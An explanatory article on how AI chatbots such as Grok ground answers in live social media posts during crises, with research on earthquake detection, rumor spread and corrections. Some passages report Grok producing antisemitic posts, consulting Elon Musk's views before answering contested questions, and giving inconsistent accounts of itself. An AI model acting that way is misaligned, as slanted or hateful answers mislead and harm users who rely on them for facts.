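# Grounding AI answers in live social media during fast-moving crises

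## What does it mean to ground an AI answer in live social media?

The language model behind a chatbot learns from a fixed set of data, and its training ends months before most people ask it anything. Grounding is the usual way around this limit. When someone asks a question, the system fetches documents and bases its answer on them. Most assistants fetch web pages. A few also search public social media posts within minutes or even seconds after they appear, and this stream of new posts is the live feed.

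The live feed matters most in the first hours of a war, an attack or a natural disaster, when people at the scene are already posting but newsrooms and officials have confirmed very little. Some posts contain facts available nowhere else. Others contain rumors, which are claims that spread before anyone has verified them and may turn out true or false. Others contain misinformation, which is false or misleading content and is called disinformation when people spread it to deceive. An assistant that searches the live feed can retrieve any of these.

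### One question under a video

Suppose a video of an explosion appears on X, formerly Twitter. The caption names a city and says the blast happened ten minutes ago. A user replies to the post, tags @grok and asks whether the video is real. Grok is xAI's chatbot, which is built into X.

The question itself contains no useful search terms, so the model writes its queries from the context, such as the caption, the city and the word "explosion". If the caption names the wrong city, the queries probably will too.

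The next step is to search for posts. xAI sells outside developers a tool for searching X, and its manual, *X Search*, lists four functions the model can call. Keyword search matches words and sorts the results by Top or Latest. Semantic search matches meaning, so a query about an explosion can also find a post about a "huge bang". The other two functions find users by name or description, and fetch a post together with its parent posts and replies. The model picks the functions and writes the queries, so two people who ask the same question may get answers based on different posts.

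The order of the results matters because the model reads so few of them. Sorting by Latest brings up a witness's post from a minute ago, along with jokes and copies posted in the same minute. Sorting by Top favors posts that have already drawn attention, and early in a crisis those may come from large accounts with nobody at the scene. In one of xAI's sample usage reports, two searches returned 44 posts, counting twice any post that both searches found, which costs 22 cents at $5 per thousand posts. xAI advises developers who want to spend less to give the model less to fetch.

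In the developers' version, the model does not process images or videos in the posts it finds unless the developer turns that setting on. With the setting off, it would have to assess other clips of the blast from their captions and what people write about them. The @grok account on X may use different settings.

Last, the model writes an answer from the selected texts. Engineers call the whole procedure of searching, selecting a few texts, and having the model write from them retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The developers' version returns citations with the answer, but public replies on X are often vaguer. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, used a language model to classify about 30,000 of Grok's answers to "is this true" queries from January and February 2026. They found that 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest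 gave a verdict with no evidence. Someone reading the reply under the explosion video would usually be unable to tell which posts it was based on.

A wrong answer can start at several points along this path. Every post about the blast may have been false, leaving the search with nothing better to return. The results may have included a sound agency report, but the model relied on a parody account instead. Or the text may have been accurate, but the model mistook old footage for new. The user sees the same mistake each time, but better source selection won't stop a model from misreading images, and improving its vision won't help when the feed contains no true posts.

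### How a post gets into an answer

An assistant is directly exposed to social media when it searches posts itself, as Grok does. It is indirectly exposed when it searches news pages and one of them repeats a post, so an assistant with no access to any social network can still pass on a rumor from X if a website has written about it. Sometimes the user supplies the post by tagging the assistant under it or pasting in a screenshot. This requires no search, and in the example the video reaches Grok before any search begins.

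To keep out bad sources, developers using xAI can exclude posts from up to 20 accounts. The exclusion applies to every keyword and semantic search but not when the model fetches a thread, so a post from an excluded account can presumably still reach the model as a reply. It also doesn't block news pages that quote the account.

Grok has both kinds of exposure, since xAI offers a separate web search tool that opens pages and extracts text from them. A search for the explosion might therefore return a post and a news story based only on that post. The story would not corroborate the post, even though they look like two sources, because corroboration requires sources that did not copy one another.

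### Which assistants can search which platforms

xAI's Grok has the easiest access to posts on X. Other companies can buy access to live posts, but their assistants don't have it by default. Pydantic, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, tells developers that only xAI's models support X search natively. An agent that runs on another company's model, such as Anthropic's Claude in Pydantic's example, can have Grok search X and then use the results. X also sells search directly. Any developer can search the last seven days of posts, which is enough for a breaking crisis, and paying customers can search back to 2006.

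Perplexity, an AI search company, runs an account on X called AskPerplexity that users can tag much as they tag Grok. An account on X lets a company's assistant reply there, but it does not by itself show that the assistant searches X's posts for evidence. Reddit, by contrast, announced licensing agreements in 2024 that gave Google and OpenAI access to its posts through its data interface.

Meta has moved furthest in this direction during 2026. In April it announced a new model for its assistant, Meta AI, and said that answers about places and trending topics would draw on public posts (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). In June it added AI Mode, a search tab on Facebook, and promised answers "grounded in what people are saying publicly across our apps", including Groups and Reels (*New AI Tools to Help You Make Things Happen on Facebook*, 2026). Meta doesn't explain in either announcement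 how the system ranks posts or handles unconfirmed claims. Its examples are mostly trips, shopping and recommendations, where a wrong post does little harm.

Since May 2026, some users of Threads, Meta's rival to X, have been able to tag @meta.ai in a post or reply and get a public answer. The test began in Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Mexico, Argentina and Singapore, according to Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?*, and Roya News' *Meta tests new feature on Threads amid user complaints* (2026) lists breaking news among the subjects on offer. In late July, Meta opened private chats with the assistant to all Threads users, according to Fielding's *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI* (2026). Ammon News' *Threads users can now chat with Meta AI in their DMs* (2026) reports that users can send posts, images and videos in these chats, and that the public version was still limited to a few markets.

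### What Grok's instructions say about the press

When a search returns both posts and news pages, the system prompt partly determines how much weight each gets. This is the set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. xAI rewrote Grok's system prompt repeatedly in 2025. By May, it included a warning against deferring automatically to mainstream authority or media. Fortune (2025) reported that in early July xAI added an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The Decoder, a technology news site, dates a further instruction against blindly trusting "secondary sources like the mainstream media" to July 11. Four days later, xAI went back to an earlier prompt.

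*GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the prompt, applies the assumption of bias to viewpoints from X users as well as the media, and encourages deep searches of X on fast-moving events. The copy is weak evidence on its own. xAI publishes prompts for the assistant and for the @grok account in a public repository under the name SpaceXAI, but the published text has not always matched the text in use. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that one sentence xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 appeared nowhere in the repository's history.

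Grok's instructions are a poor guide to what it cites. In February 2025, Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute asked Grok-2 about the coming German elections. According to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), the great majority of its sources were official websites or mainstream news organizations, and Adami could find no pattern in the X posts it cited. A year later, after several changes to its instructions, *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that Grok still relied on sources such as Wikipedia and Reuters. This is mildly reassuring, but reporters have weeks to cover an election, whereas ten minutes after an explosion there may be no Reuters story to cite.

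Asking the chatbot is a poor way to settle such questions, because its description of itself is also generated text. Elon Musk, who owns X, once posted a screenshot in which Grok-3 dismissed a technology news outlet as "garbage" and praised X as the place for unfiltered news. When NBC News tried the same thing, CJR reports, Grok repeatedly called the outlet well regarded. With live search, a chatbot's description of itself may even come from the feed. xAI, quoted in Willison (2025), explained a 2025 failure by saying that Grok had no surname, searched the internet when users asked for one, and picked up a viral meme about itself.

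Logs of the searches a system ran are much better evidence. They showed that Grok 4 looked up Musk's views before answering questions on abortion and the First Amendment, although The Decoder points out that its official prompt contained no instruction to do so.

### Who asks, and how soon

People made 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025, according to a count by Renault and colleagues cited by Wack and Warren. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the fullest picture of what people want from Grok. The researchers randomly sampled Grok's replies on X from March 7, 2025, the day users could first tag it in threads, to May 28. They retrieved the prompt that triggered each reply and the post the prompt was about, which gave them 169,137 prompt-reply pairs and 69,157 distinct target posts. They used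 a language model to sort the prompts by purpose. When checked against 500 pairs labeled by two research assistants, the model had an average balanced accuracy of 0.767 on purpose, so the shares below are approximate.

| Purpose of the prompt | Share |
|---|---|
| Request for information | 36.6% |
| Verification of a claim | 17.8% |
| Debate | 12.5% |
| Humor | 9.9% |
| Help understanding a post | 4.4% |

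In the sample, 79.8% of prompts were replies in an existing thread, as in the explosion example, where somebody sees a post and asks about it. War came up in 9.5% of the pairs and politics in 38%. Most people were only trying Grok out, and 76.8% of users prompted it just once.

The median reply from Grok got 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. So a wrong answer mostly misleads the person who asked for it, unless someone shares a screenshot or the thread is very popular.

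Bobek and colleagues also compared Grok with Community Notes, the system in which X's users correct posts themselves. A contributor marks a post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading" and writes a short note explaining why, with links. Other contributors rate the note, and X shows it to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree in their ratings find it helpful. Few notes meet this condition. Of the posts that people had asked Grok about, 4.9% received a note, and fewer than 1% had one shown to everyone.

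Grok usually responds before a visible note appears. Users had called on it first for 85.7% of the posts that eventually got a visible note. The median time from a post to its first visible note was 21 hours. Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to answer, but the median request for verification came six hours after the post. In a fast-moving crisis, that six-hour delay matters far more than Grok's speed. X has since added another possible delay by limiting Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high, as it presumably would be during a major attack.

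Grok's lead over Community Notes also depends on whether a note is timed from when it was written or from when it became visible. Wack and Warren timed notes from when they were written and found a much smaller lead. Among posts with a note, the first note came before the first query to Grok 45.5% of the time, and the median note came half an hour after the query. Much of Grok's lead is therefore the time raters need to agree on a note. Both teams worked from samples, so the first query in their data was often not the actual first, and the true lead is probably somewhat larger. Neither figure measures whether the early answer was right.

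X never displays a Community Note that marks a post as "not misleading", however many raters find it helpful. Contributors still wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. If people doubt a witness's explosion video and it is genuine, Grok can post a public reply saying so within minutes, but X won't display a note that does the same.

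## How much sooner do social posts report a crisis than other sources?

Grok's quick replies help in an emergency only if people have already posted something for it to find. Since about 2009, researchers in crisis informatics, the study of how people use information technology in emergencies, have measured how early such posts appear, mostly on Twitter. This is easiest to measure for earthquakes because seismometers record the time of the shaking to the second.

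### Detecting earthquakes from posts

In August 2009, researchers at the University of Tokyo launched Toretter, a system that watched Japanese tweets for signs of an earthquake and e-mailed its users when it found one. *Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users* (Sakaki, Okazaki and Matsuo, 2010) describes how the program searched every three seconds for new posts containing the words for "earthquake" or "shaking". A classifier then tried to separate reports of a quake from other uses of those words, such as posts about attending an earthquake conference or shaking hands with a boss. About 35% of the posts it accepted were not reports of a quake.

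Toretter made up for its weak classifier by waiting for several posts. If each accepted post has a 0.35 chance of being a mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all *n* are mistakes is 0.35 to the power *n*. The probability of an earthquake would then be 88% with two posts and 96% with three. The alarm went off above 95%, so three posts could be enough.

The calculation fails if people copy one another, so Sakaki and colleagues looked for users who posted about an event soon after someone they followed had done so. They found very little of this for earthquakes and typhoons, but a great deal for a new Nintendo game. People who feel an earthquake can report it without hearing about it from others. A rumor about who planted a bomb presumably spreads more like news of the game, so the number of people repeating it is weak evidence that it is true.

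Over two months, Toretter detected 24 of the 25 earthquakes strong enough for most people indoors to feel, 20 of them promptly. With weaker quakes included, it detected 70 of 78. For the ten quakes with published times, Toretter sent its e-mail between 19 and 95 seconds after the shaking began, with a median of about half a minute. The Japan Meteorological Agency's announcements reached television after six minutes on average. But since 2007 the agency had also run a separate early warning service, which detects a quake's fast first waves and can raise the alarm before the damaging ones arrive. Toretter also located earthquakes poorly, with its best method missing the center by an average of three degrees of latitude and longitude, or roughly 300 km.

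The US Geological Survey (USGS) tested a simpler detector on posts from around the world. Earle, Bowden and Guy (2011), in *Twitter earthquake detection*, counted posts containing "earthquake" or one of four equivalents in other languages. They left out replies, reposts and anything with a link, since those usually came from people reacting to news. The detector compared the number of posts in the last minute with the average per minute over the hour before. At the moderate setting, it raised an alarm when the last minute's count was more than 10 above four times that average. The count therefore had to exceed 10 after an hour with almost no earthquake posts, or 30 after an hour that averaged five a minute.

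| Setting | Confirmed earthquakes | Possible earthquakes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 61 | 10 | 75 |
| Moderate | 48 | 3 | 2 |
| Conservative | 18 | 1 | 0 |

About 75% of the detections at the moderate setting came within two minutes, while the USGS usually took between two and 20 minutes to publish a location and magnitude. The USGS catalog lists 5,175 earthquakes for the test period, but most were too weak or too remote for anyone to feel. The false-alarm count is probably too low, because Earle and colleagues chose the settings using the same posts they tested them on.

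One of the two false alarms came from an earthquake drill in California, and the other from the sonic boom of a landing space shuttle. Many posts about the boom said it was not an earthquake. The detector only counted words, so a language model that read the posts could have avoided this mistake.

Earle and colleagues collected no immediate posts from Samoan communities after the September 2009 Samoa earthquake, which caused a deadly tsunami, so interpreting posts better would not have helped. Posts about the quake increased only gradually as news reports spread, and the detector never triggered. They consider this correct behavior because the detector was designed to find people who had felt shaking. It would still have been a serious miss for someone relying on the live feed to learn about the disaster.

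### Three timelines

Three well-documented cases cover most of the steps from the event to the first news report, though no single study times them all. The times below count from the shaking or the explosion.

| | Chiba earthquake, Japan, August 2009 | Morgan Hill earthquake, California, March 2009 | Boston Marathon bombing, April 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First posts | Under 19 seconds | 19 seconds | Within 3 minutes |
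| Automatic detection from posts | 19 seconds | Under a minute (estimate) | Not attempted |
| First official notice | About 5 minutes | 22 seconds, without a magnitude | 9 to 10 minutes, to hospitals |
| First news report | The official bulletin, on television | Not recorded | After the notice to hospitals |

*OMG Earthquake! Can Twitter Improve Earthquake Response?* (Earle, Guy and colleagues, 2010) reports that, in the magnitude 4.3 Morgan Hill earthquake, the first post with a location appeared three seconds before the local seismic network released an automatic location. The post read "omfg, earthquake". By 60 seconds, posts gave a rough outline of the area where people had felt the quake. The first answer to the USGS's online questionnaire arrived at 140 seconds, and the first instrument-based map of the shaking took six minutes.

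Posts appeared only slightly sooner than instrument reports in northern California, which had the fastest seismic network in the country. In parts of the United States with fewer seismometers, official reports took about eight minutes on average, and outside the country the USGS took an average of 20 minutes to post the location of a large quake. Live posts should therefore save the most time in places with few instruments, though those places may also have few people posting, as Samoa did.

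For earthquakes, posts are no longer the fastest source. When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Türkiye in February 2023, an app that uses phones as motion sensors detected it in 12.1 seconds with readings from only 20 phones, according to *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*. Google's version runs by default on most Android phones, according to *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception* (2026). The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre (EMSC) detects earthquakes within 10 to 90 seconds from sudden jumps in visits to its website and use of its app, according to Bossu. In an earlier test on quakes from 2016 and 2017, detections from tweets and the EMSC's website and app were 85% accurate on their own and 97% when combined with seismic data, MIT Technology Review reports.

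There is no comparable network of sensors for a bombing, a plane crash or a riot. Eyewitness posts matter more in these cases, but it is harder to measure how much sooner they appear than other reports.

### Attacks, crashes and the news agencies

In *Twitter as a Sentinel in Emergency Situations*, Cassa, Chunara and colleagues (2013) studied posts sent within 35 miles of the finish line after the Boston Marathon bombing, searching for words such as "explosion" and "exploded". The first match appeared three minutes after the bombs went off. Only one such post had appeared in the area the day before, so even a few stood out. Some gave a street address. The state alerted emergency departments after nine or ten minutes, and posts from the Associated Press, CNN and a local station followed. Medics, police and reporters were already at the finish line, so an explosion on an ordinary street might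 have taken longer to reach official channels.

*Finding the signal in the noise* (Callcut, Moore and colleagues, 2017) draws on 3.8 million tweets about five American emergencies, including the Boston bombing. The first relevant post appeared within two minutes of each emergency, and before the first emergency call in four of the five. Someone posted about the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco 30 seconds after it happened. Callcut and colleagues proposed putting hospitals on standby when posts reached 200 a minute. Posts reached that rate two minutes after the 2014 earthquake in Napa, California, seven minutes after the Boston bombing and 18 minutes after the plane crash.

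The gap between 30 seconds and 18 minutes matters for chatbots. A detector waits for many posts, which partly protects it against a single mistake, but an assistant that someone tags under the first post may answer when that post is the only evidence.

The hospital alarm would probably be less reliable in use than it looks in the paper. Callcut and colleagues found posts about the five emergencies by searching for words such as "Asiana" and "Newtown", which nobody would have known to look for beforehand. They used general terms such as "crash" and "attack" only in a test for false alarms around the 2016 Super Bowl, when the alarm stayed silent even after someone stabbed a police officer nearby. Because the two tests used different searches, they don't show that one setting can both catch emergencies and ignore ordinary news.

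The best evidence against social media's speed advantage comes from *Can Twitter Replace Newswire for Breaking News?* (Petrovic, Osborne and colleagues, 2021), which compared 77 days of tweets from 2011 with news agency articles. Neither source consistently reported major events first. Twitter's main advantage was its coverage of many minor events that the agencies ignored. According to Press Gazette's report on the study, Twitter was faster on the Oslo car bomb and the start of the London riots, but more than 15 minutes slower on the fall of Tripoli and the arrest of the Serbian war crimes suspect Goran Hadžić. A bomb in a city center has hundreds of witnesses who can post before any official announcement, while an arrest has few witnesses and usually becomes public through an announcement, which news agencies are well placed to report.

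A study of the 2015 Nepal earthquakes seems to favor Twitter much more strongly, but it can't show which source was faster in the first hours. *Newswire versus Social Media for Disaster Response and Recovery* (Verma, Karimi and colleagues, 2019) matched tweets to news articles on the same subject and found that about 92% of the tweets came first. It measured the difference in days, and its English-language news collection began three days after the first earthquake. Also, 77% of the tweets collected contained a link, so many were probably passing on somebody else's report.

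### What posts add once an event is known

Emergency workers soon know that an earthquake has happened, but they also need to know which roads are blocked, where people are trapped and what is on fire. Researchers call this knowledge situational awareness. *Evolution of a Search*, a study of Twitter searches during Superstorm Sandy, defines it as all the available knowledge that someone can combine into a coherent picture to deal with a situation.

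*Microblogging during two natural hazards events*, an influential 2010 study by Sarah Vieweg and colleagues, examined tweets from the Red River floods and Oklahoma grass fires of spring 2009. The tweets included reports of water levels, the position of the fires, road conditions and evacuations. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, some people in Houston who couldn't get through to emergency services posted their addresses and asked for rescue. Such posts can save lives, but they are out of date as soon as rescuers arrive.

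Only a small share of posts are useful. Among the Nepal tweets that came before a matching article, Verma and colleagues judged that 9.08% contained information someone could act on. Much of the research since then has therefore focused on sorting posts. In Artificial Intelligence for Disaster Response (AIDR), people labeled a sample of posts during a disaster, and a classifier trained on those labels sorted the rest. Starting in 2018, the Incident Streams evaluation at the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running series of tests for search systems, tested systems on labeling posts by type of information and urgency. A later evaluation, CrisisFACTS, tested systems on writing daily summaries of a disaster from posts and news articles, which is close to what a chatbot with live search does.

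### Can a language model judge which posts are plausible?

Most automated systems treat all posts classified under the same category, such as "infrastructure damage", as equally credible. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, May 2026) proposes a way to assess the credibility of each post. Its system gives a language model the post, the estimated shaking at the post's location, and the USGS's automatic estimates of deaths and economic losses. The model rates the post's plausibility from 1 to 5 and its own confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. The system repeats this three times and averages the results.

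The system then divides the posts into four groups and writes a separate report on each. Plausible claims rated with high confidence can go into a first briefing, while those rated with low confidence, such as damage to a bridge, are leads for someone to check.

Douglas and colleagues tried this on six earthquakes from 2014 to 2021 with Gemma 2, a small Google model. They describe a collection of more than 200,000 posts, although the counts in their results add up to 28,681. They measured how much the ratings varied using entropy, which is zero if every post gets the same score and 2.32 bits if the five scores are equally common. The entropy of the plausibility ratings ranged from 0.89 bits for Haiti to 1.82 for Napa. The model often reported 100% confidence, a pattern other research has also found in language models.

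This is weak evidence that the method works. Treating every post alike gives an entropy of zero by definition, so any variation counts as an improvement, and a model that picked scores at random would get close to the maximum entropy. Douglas and colleagues found that the separate reports often differed from one another, but they did not test whether posts rated plausible were more often true or whether the reports helped anyone. They say the system is not a fact-checker.

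In March 2025, a strong earthquake in Myanmar brought down a high-rise in distant Bangkok, while the rest of the city suffered little structural damage. A system that compared posts with the expected damage in Bangkok might have rated the first reports of the collapse implausible, even though they were true and urgent. For attacks and riots, there may be no independent damage estimate to compare posts with.

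### Who and what the feed leaves out

Even in good conditions, very few people post. Several million people probably felt the Morgan Hill earthquake, in a region where Twitter use was among the highest in the world. Earle and colleagues found about 500 posts from the first six minutes that included a location. The USGS eventually received more than 17,000 responses to its questionnaire.

The people hit hardest by a disaster may post the least. Earle and colleagues assume that people in the most violent shaking will be trying to save their lives, and they warn that a major earthquake could cut power and internet access around the fault. An area with no posts may therefore be unharmed or cut off. An assistant that summarizes only the posts it finds could easily describe the less affected areas and omit the worst-hit ones.

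The location of a post is often wrong or missing. Earle and colleagues lost about half of the relevant tweets by requiring a location. Most of the locations they had came from users' profiles, so a New Yorker tweeting on vacation in San Francisco would appear to be in New York. Averaging many posts can reduce such errors when mapping an earthquake, but it doesn't help someone asking about a single video. Place names in the text are another clue, and *Entity Linking for real-time geolocation of natural disasters from social network posts* used them to study a damaging 2019 earthquake in southeastern France.

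Detection also depends on language. The USGS detector searched for five words, none of them Japanese, Chinese or Turkish, so it missed people who described the shaking in other words. Bossu (2021) adds that detection from tweets works only where Twitter is popular.

This has also become harder to study. In February 2023, Twitter announced that it would end free academic access to its data, as snurb.info's *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API* (2024) recounts. Volunteers who were using tweets that month to support the rescue effort after the earthquake in Türkiye had to keep rewriting their code as the flow of data slowed, TIME reported. The new access plans cost $100, $5,000 or $42,000 a month, according to Research Professional News.

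The best measurements of delay come from Twitter between 2009 and 2014. Even the 2026 study by Douglas and colleagues used old posts. Twitter has since changed its owner, name and rules, so a witness's post today may not appear or surface as quickly as it did in Boston.

Users and official sources are also spread across more platforms. EMSC now distributes earthquake information through Bluesky, Telegram and Messenger as well as X, according to EMSC's *The LastQuake system*. Canada's official earthquake account stopped updating on X in January 2024, according to Mackin (2023), *Federal earthquake notification account on the former Twitter to be discontinued*. An assistant that searches only X will miss witnesses who post elsewhere and may miss official corrections.

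### What witnesses can tell us early

Witnesses are good at reporting what they have just felt or seen. Within minutes, their posts can show that something has happened, roughly where, and what damage is visible. In Boston, those facts were available before hospitals received the alert. They are also relatively easy to corroborate, because many people can see the same explosion separately.

People at the scene of a crisis can still be wrong about what they can't observe. After the Morgan Hill earthquake, people guessed at its magnitude without knowing how far away it was. Two of the early posts about the Boston bombing blamed Koreans. According to Callcut and colleagues, the vast majority of early information about the San Francisco plane crash was wrong, even though the first post was fast and correct. The cause of an event and the people responsible usually become clear only after an investigation.

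Death tolls also take time, because someone has to reach the victims and count them. At Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, the first report of casualties came about 40 minutes after the first emergency calls. For the first hour, there was a median of only 10 posts a minute, compared with 2,564 after the Boston bombing. Callcut and colleagues suggest that few people inside an elementary school had a device they could post from.

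## Why do false claims spread in the first hours of a crisis?

After a bombing, people want to know who did it, how many died and whether there is a second bomb, and for hours nobody can tell them. So they exchange guesses, secondhand reports and explanations until they have a story that seems to fit. Researchers call this collective sensemaking. Many of the resulting false rumors come from people who believe them.

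In the 1940s, the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that the amount of rumor depends on how important a subject is to the people involved, multiplied by how ambiguous the evidence is, so there is no rumor if either factor is zero. Just after an attack, both are high. The factors have no units, so the formula can't predict how many rumors will appear, but it suggests that trustworthy information should reduce them. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015) recounts one of Allport and Postman's tests. Before President Roosevelt spoke about the attack on Pearl Harbor, 69% of a group of students believed that American losses were worse than the government had said. Five days later, after the speech, 46% of a similar group believed it.

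### How a guess becomes a claim

In *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014) used about 10.6 million tweets from the week of the Boston Marathon bombing to trace a false rumor to its probable origin. At about 6:30 on the evening of the bombing, NBC News tweeted that an eight-year-old spectator had died. About 45 minutes later, a user who had apparently misunderstood the news mourned an eight-year-old girl killed while running the marathon. Within minutes, another user added a photo of a girl in a race, which Starbird and colleagues consider a deliberate fake. That post got only 33 retweets in their data, but others retold the story in their own words, and more than 90,000 tweets repeated it.

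Three days after the bombing, the FBI released grainy pictures of two suspects. Several users thought one of them looked like Sunil Tripathi, a student who had been missing for a month. For about six hours, one to three tweets a minute linked Tripathi to the attack, and most were speculation. Then, shortly before 3 a.m., two users falsely wrote that the Boston police had identified him as a suspect. False tweets rose from 40 in ten minutes to 4,690, and some news outlets repeated the claim. The FBI named the real suspects just before 6:40 a.m., and it later emerged that Tripathi had died weeks before the bombing.

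Although there was no new evidence against Tripathi at 3 a.m., the claim spread because people now believed it came from the police, and anyone who checked would have found plenty of tweets repeating it.

### How long corrections take

The first large study of false rumors on Twitter reached an optimistic conclusion. In *Twitter Under Crisis*, Mendoza, Poblete and Castillo (2010) examined how people used the site after the magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile that February. From 4.7 million tweets posted over four days, they picked seven claims that proved true and seven that proved false, most with about a thousand tweets or more. About 95% of the tweets about the true claims affirmed them, while about half of those about the false claims denied them, according to the team's later summary in *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media* (Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete,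 2013). The team concluded that software might be able to detect false rumors from other users' doubts.

One of the true claims was that a tsunami had hit the coastal towns of Iloca and Duao. The authorities at first ignored it, so a system that waited for official confirmation would have withheld a correct and urgent warning.

Starbird and colleagues sorted the Boston tweets in a similar way and found far fewer corrections.

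| False rumor | Tweets repeating it | Tweets correcting it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| US forces or security contractors carried out the attack | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
| Sunil Tripathi was a bomber | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

Both teams chose their rumors by hand, so neither result shows how much correction a typical rumor gets. Some rumors are also much easier to end than others. Naming the real suspects stopped most of the claims about Tripathi within a few hours. The rumor about a government plot returned even after the arrest, presumably because people who suspect the government don't trust its announcements.

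In Boston, corrections tended to rise and fall along with the rumor, but they often started later. The story about the girl also kept circulating at a low level after people had stopped correcting it.

Zubiaga and colleagues measured the delay across a wider range of news. Journalists on their team followed nine stories from 2014 and 2015, including the Sydney siege, the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo and the Germanwings plane crash, and identified rumors among the widely retweeted posts. Of the 330 rumors they analyzed, 159 were true, 68 were false and 103 were never resolved. The median true rumor took about two hours to resolve, and the median false one took over 14. These medians come from only 129 rumors, because the journalists couldn't find a tweet that resolved the others.

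A single clear photograph may prove that something happened, but disproving it is usually harder, since the lack of a photograph could just mean that nobody has posted one yet. A search in the first hour is therefore likely to find neither reliable confirmation of a true rumor nor a reliable denial of a false one. Bobek and colleagues found that the median request for Grok to verify a post comes six hours after the post. Judging by the journalists' timings, people have by then confirmed most of the true rumors but are still repeating most of the false ones unchallenged.

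Before a rumor was resolved, the tweets themselves contained few clues about whether it was true. Zubiaga and colleagues recorded whether each tweet included evidence, such as a link, a picture or a quotation. At that stage, a median of 89% of tweets about false rumors included evidence, compared with 85% for true ones. Supporters of a rumor generally outnumbered people who questioned it, except when it was false and somebody had already debunked it. Tweets denying a rumor got the fewest retweets.

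News organizations also spread false rumors. Nearly all the accounts with the highest ratio of followers to accounts followed were news outlets, and these accounts tended to support rumors whether or not they were true, usually citing a source. An assistant that relied only on large, well-sourced accounts would therefore still have passed on some of the false rumors.

### Do false claims spread faster than true ones?

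*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that false claims spread quickly. The study examined claims that six fact-checking organizations had investigated, which about three million people spread in about 126,000 cascades (a cascade is a tweet and all its retweets). True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after controlling for the original poster's activity and follower count. Removing bots from the data did not change the overall pattern.

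Vosoughi and colleagues suspect that novelty is part of the reason. They found that false rumors differed more than true ones from what users had seen on Twitter in the previous 60 days. Replies to false rumors also expressed more surprise and disgust. This makes sense in a crisis, since an invented report isn't limited by what happened. But the results combine all subjects from 2006 to 2017, and the effect was weaker for terrorism and natural disasters than for politics. The difference is probably less than sixfold for claims in a typical emergency.

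The main criticism is about how the study's claims were selected. Poynter (2018) pointed out that the study covered claims that fact-checkers had examined, while most headlines presented it as a comparison of truth and falsehood in general. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the example of a tsunami hitting the Philippines. The news would reach millions of people within hours, but no fact-checker would bother to rate it true.

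Vosoughi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and had three students rate another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organization had covered. The results were nearly identical. But the researchers found these cascades with a program designed to detect rumors, so this sample probably also left out facts that nobody disputed. The study is therefore best read as evidence about doubtful claims. This limitation matters less for a chatbot, because people mostly ask it to verify things they doubt.

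Researchers also debate whether false claims spread in a different pattern from true ones. Vosoughi and colleagues reported that false claims traveled through longer chains of people than true ones. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, found that this difference disappeared among stories that had reached the same number of people. People seem more likely to pass on false stories, and stories that reach more people tend to form longer chains. Ugander told Stanford News (2021) that if long chains had been typical of false stories, platforms could have used them as a warning sign.

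The chains are also partly guesswork. Twitter's data links every retweet to the original post, even if the user saw it through a friend's retweet, so researchers have to infer who retweeted whom. In *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) reconstructed about 40,000 of the same cascades under different assumptions. For cascades of more than about 100 people, two reconstructions usually had less than a fifth of their links in common. This casts doubt on claims about the length of the chains, but not on the sixfold difference in speed, since counting how many people have shared a post doesn't require knowing where they saw it.

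Other studies have mixed results. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023), which covers Chile's 2019 protests and the COVID-19 pandemic, found that false content took two hours to reach a size that true content reached in six, although true content about COVID-19 eventually grew larger. But in the nine stories that Zubiaga and colleagues followed, early tweets supporting true rumors got more retweets than those supporting false ones. So how fast a claim is spreading is weak evidence of whether it is true.

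### Old footage, AI video and payment

A false claim about a crisis is more convincing with a picture, and old pictures are always available. In *Faking Sandy*, Gupta, Lamba and colleagues (2013) found 10,350 tweets containing one of eight fake images of Hurricane Sandy, including some of sharks swimming through flooded streets. Of these tweets, 86% were retweets. The images circulated for about 12 hours before sharing rose sharply, and posts from 30 users accounted for 90% of the retweets.

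Only 11% of the retweets were of an account that the user followed. Gupta and colleagues concluded that people in a crisis pass on what they find through search and trending topics. This is probably partly true, but Twitter credits retweets to the original poster. If someone saw a shark picture because a friend had retweeted it, the data would link them to the stranger who first posted it. The real share that spread between followers was therefore probably higher than 11%, and the 30 users probably had less direct influence than it appears.

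More reused footage spread after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, starting a war. A viral clip said to show a drone attack on the US embassy in Riyadh was of an earlier car accident in the city, according to EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* (2026). Atkinson (2026) found in *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation* that a video said to show an Iranian strike on Dubai's Jebel Ali port was from July 2021, when a container ship caught fire there. The port and the explosion were both real, so recognizing the place would not have exposed the error.

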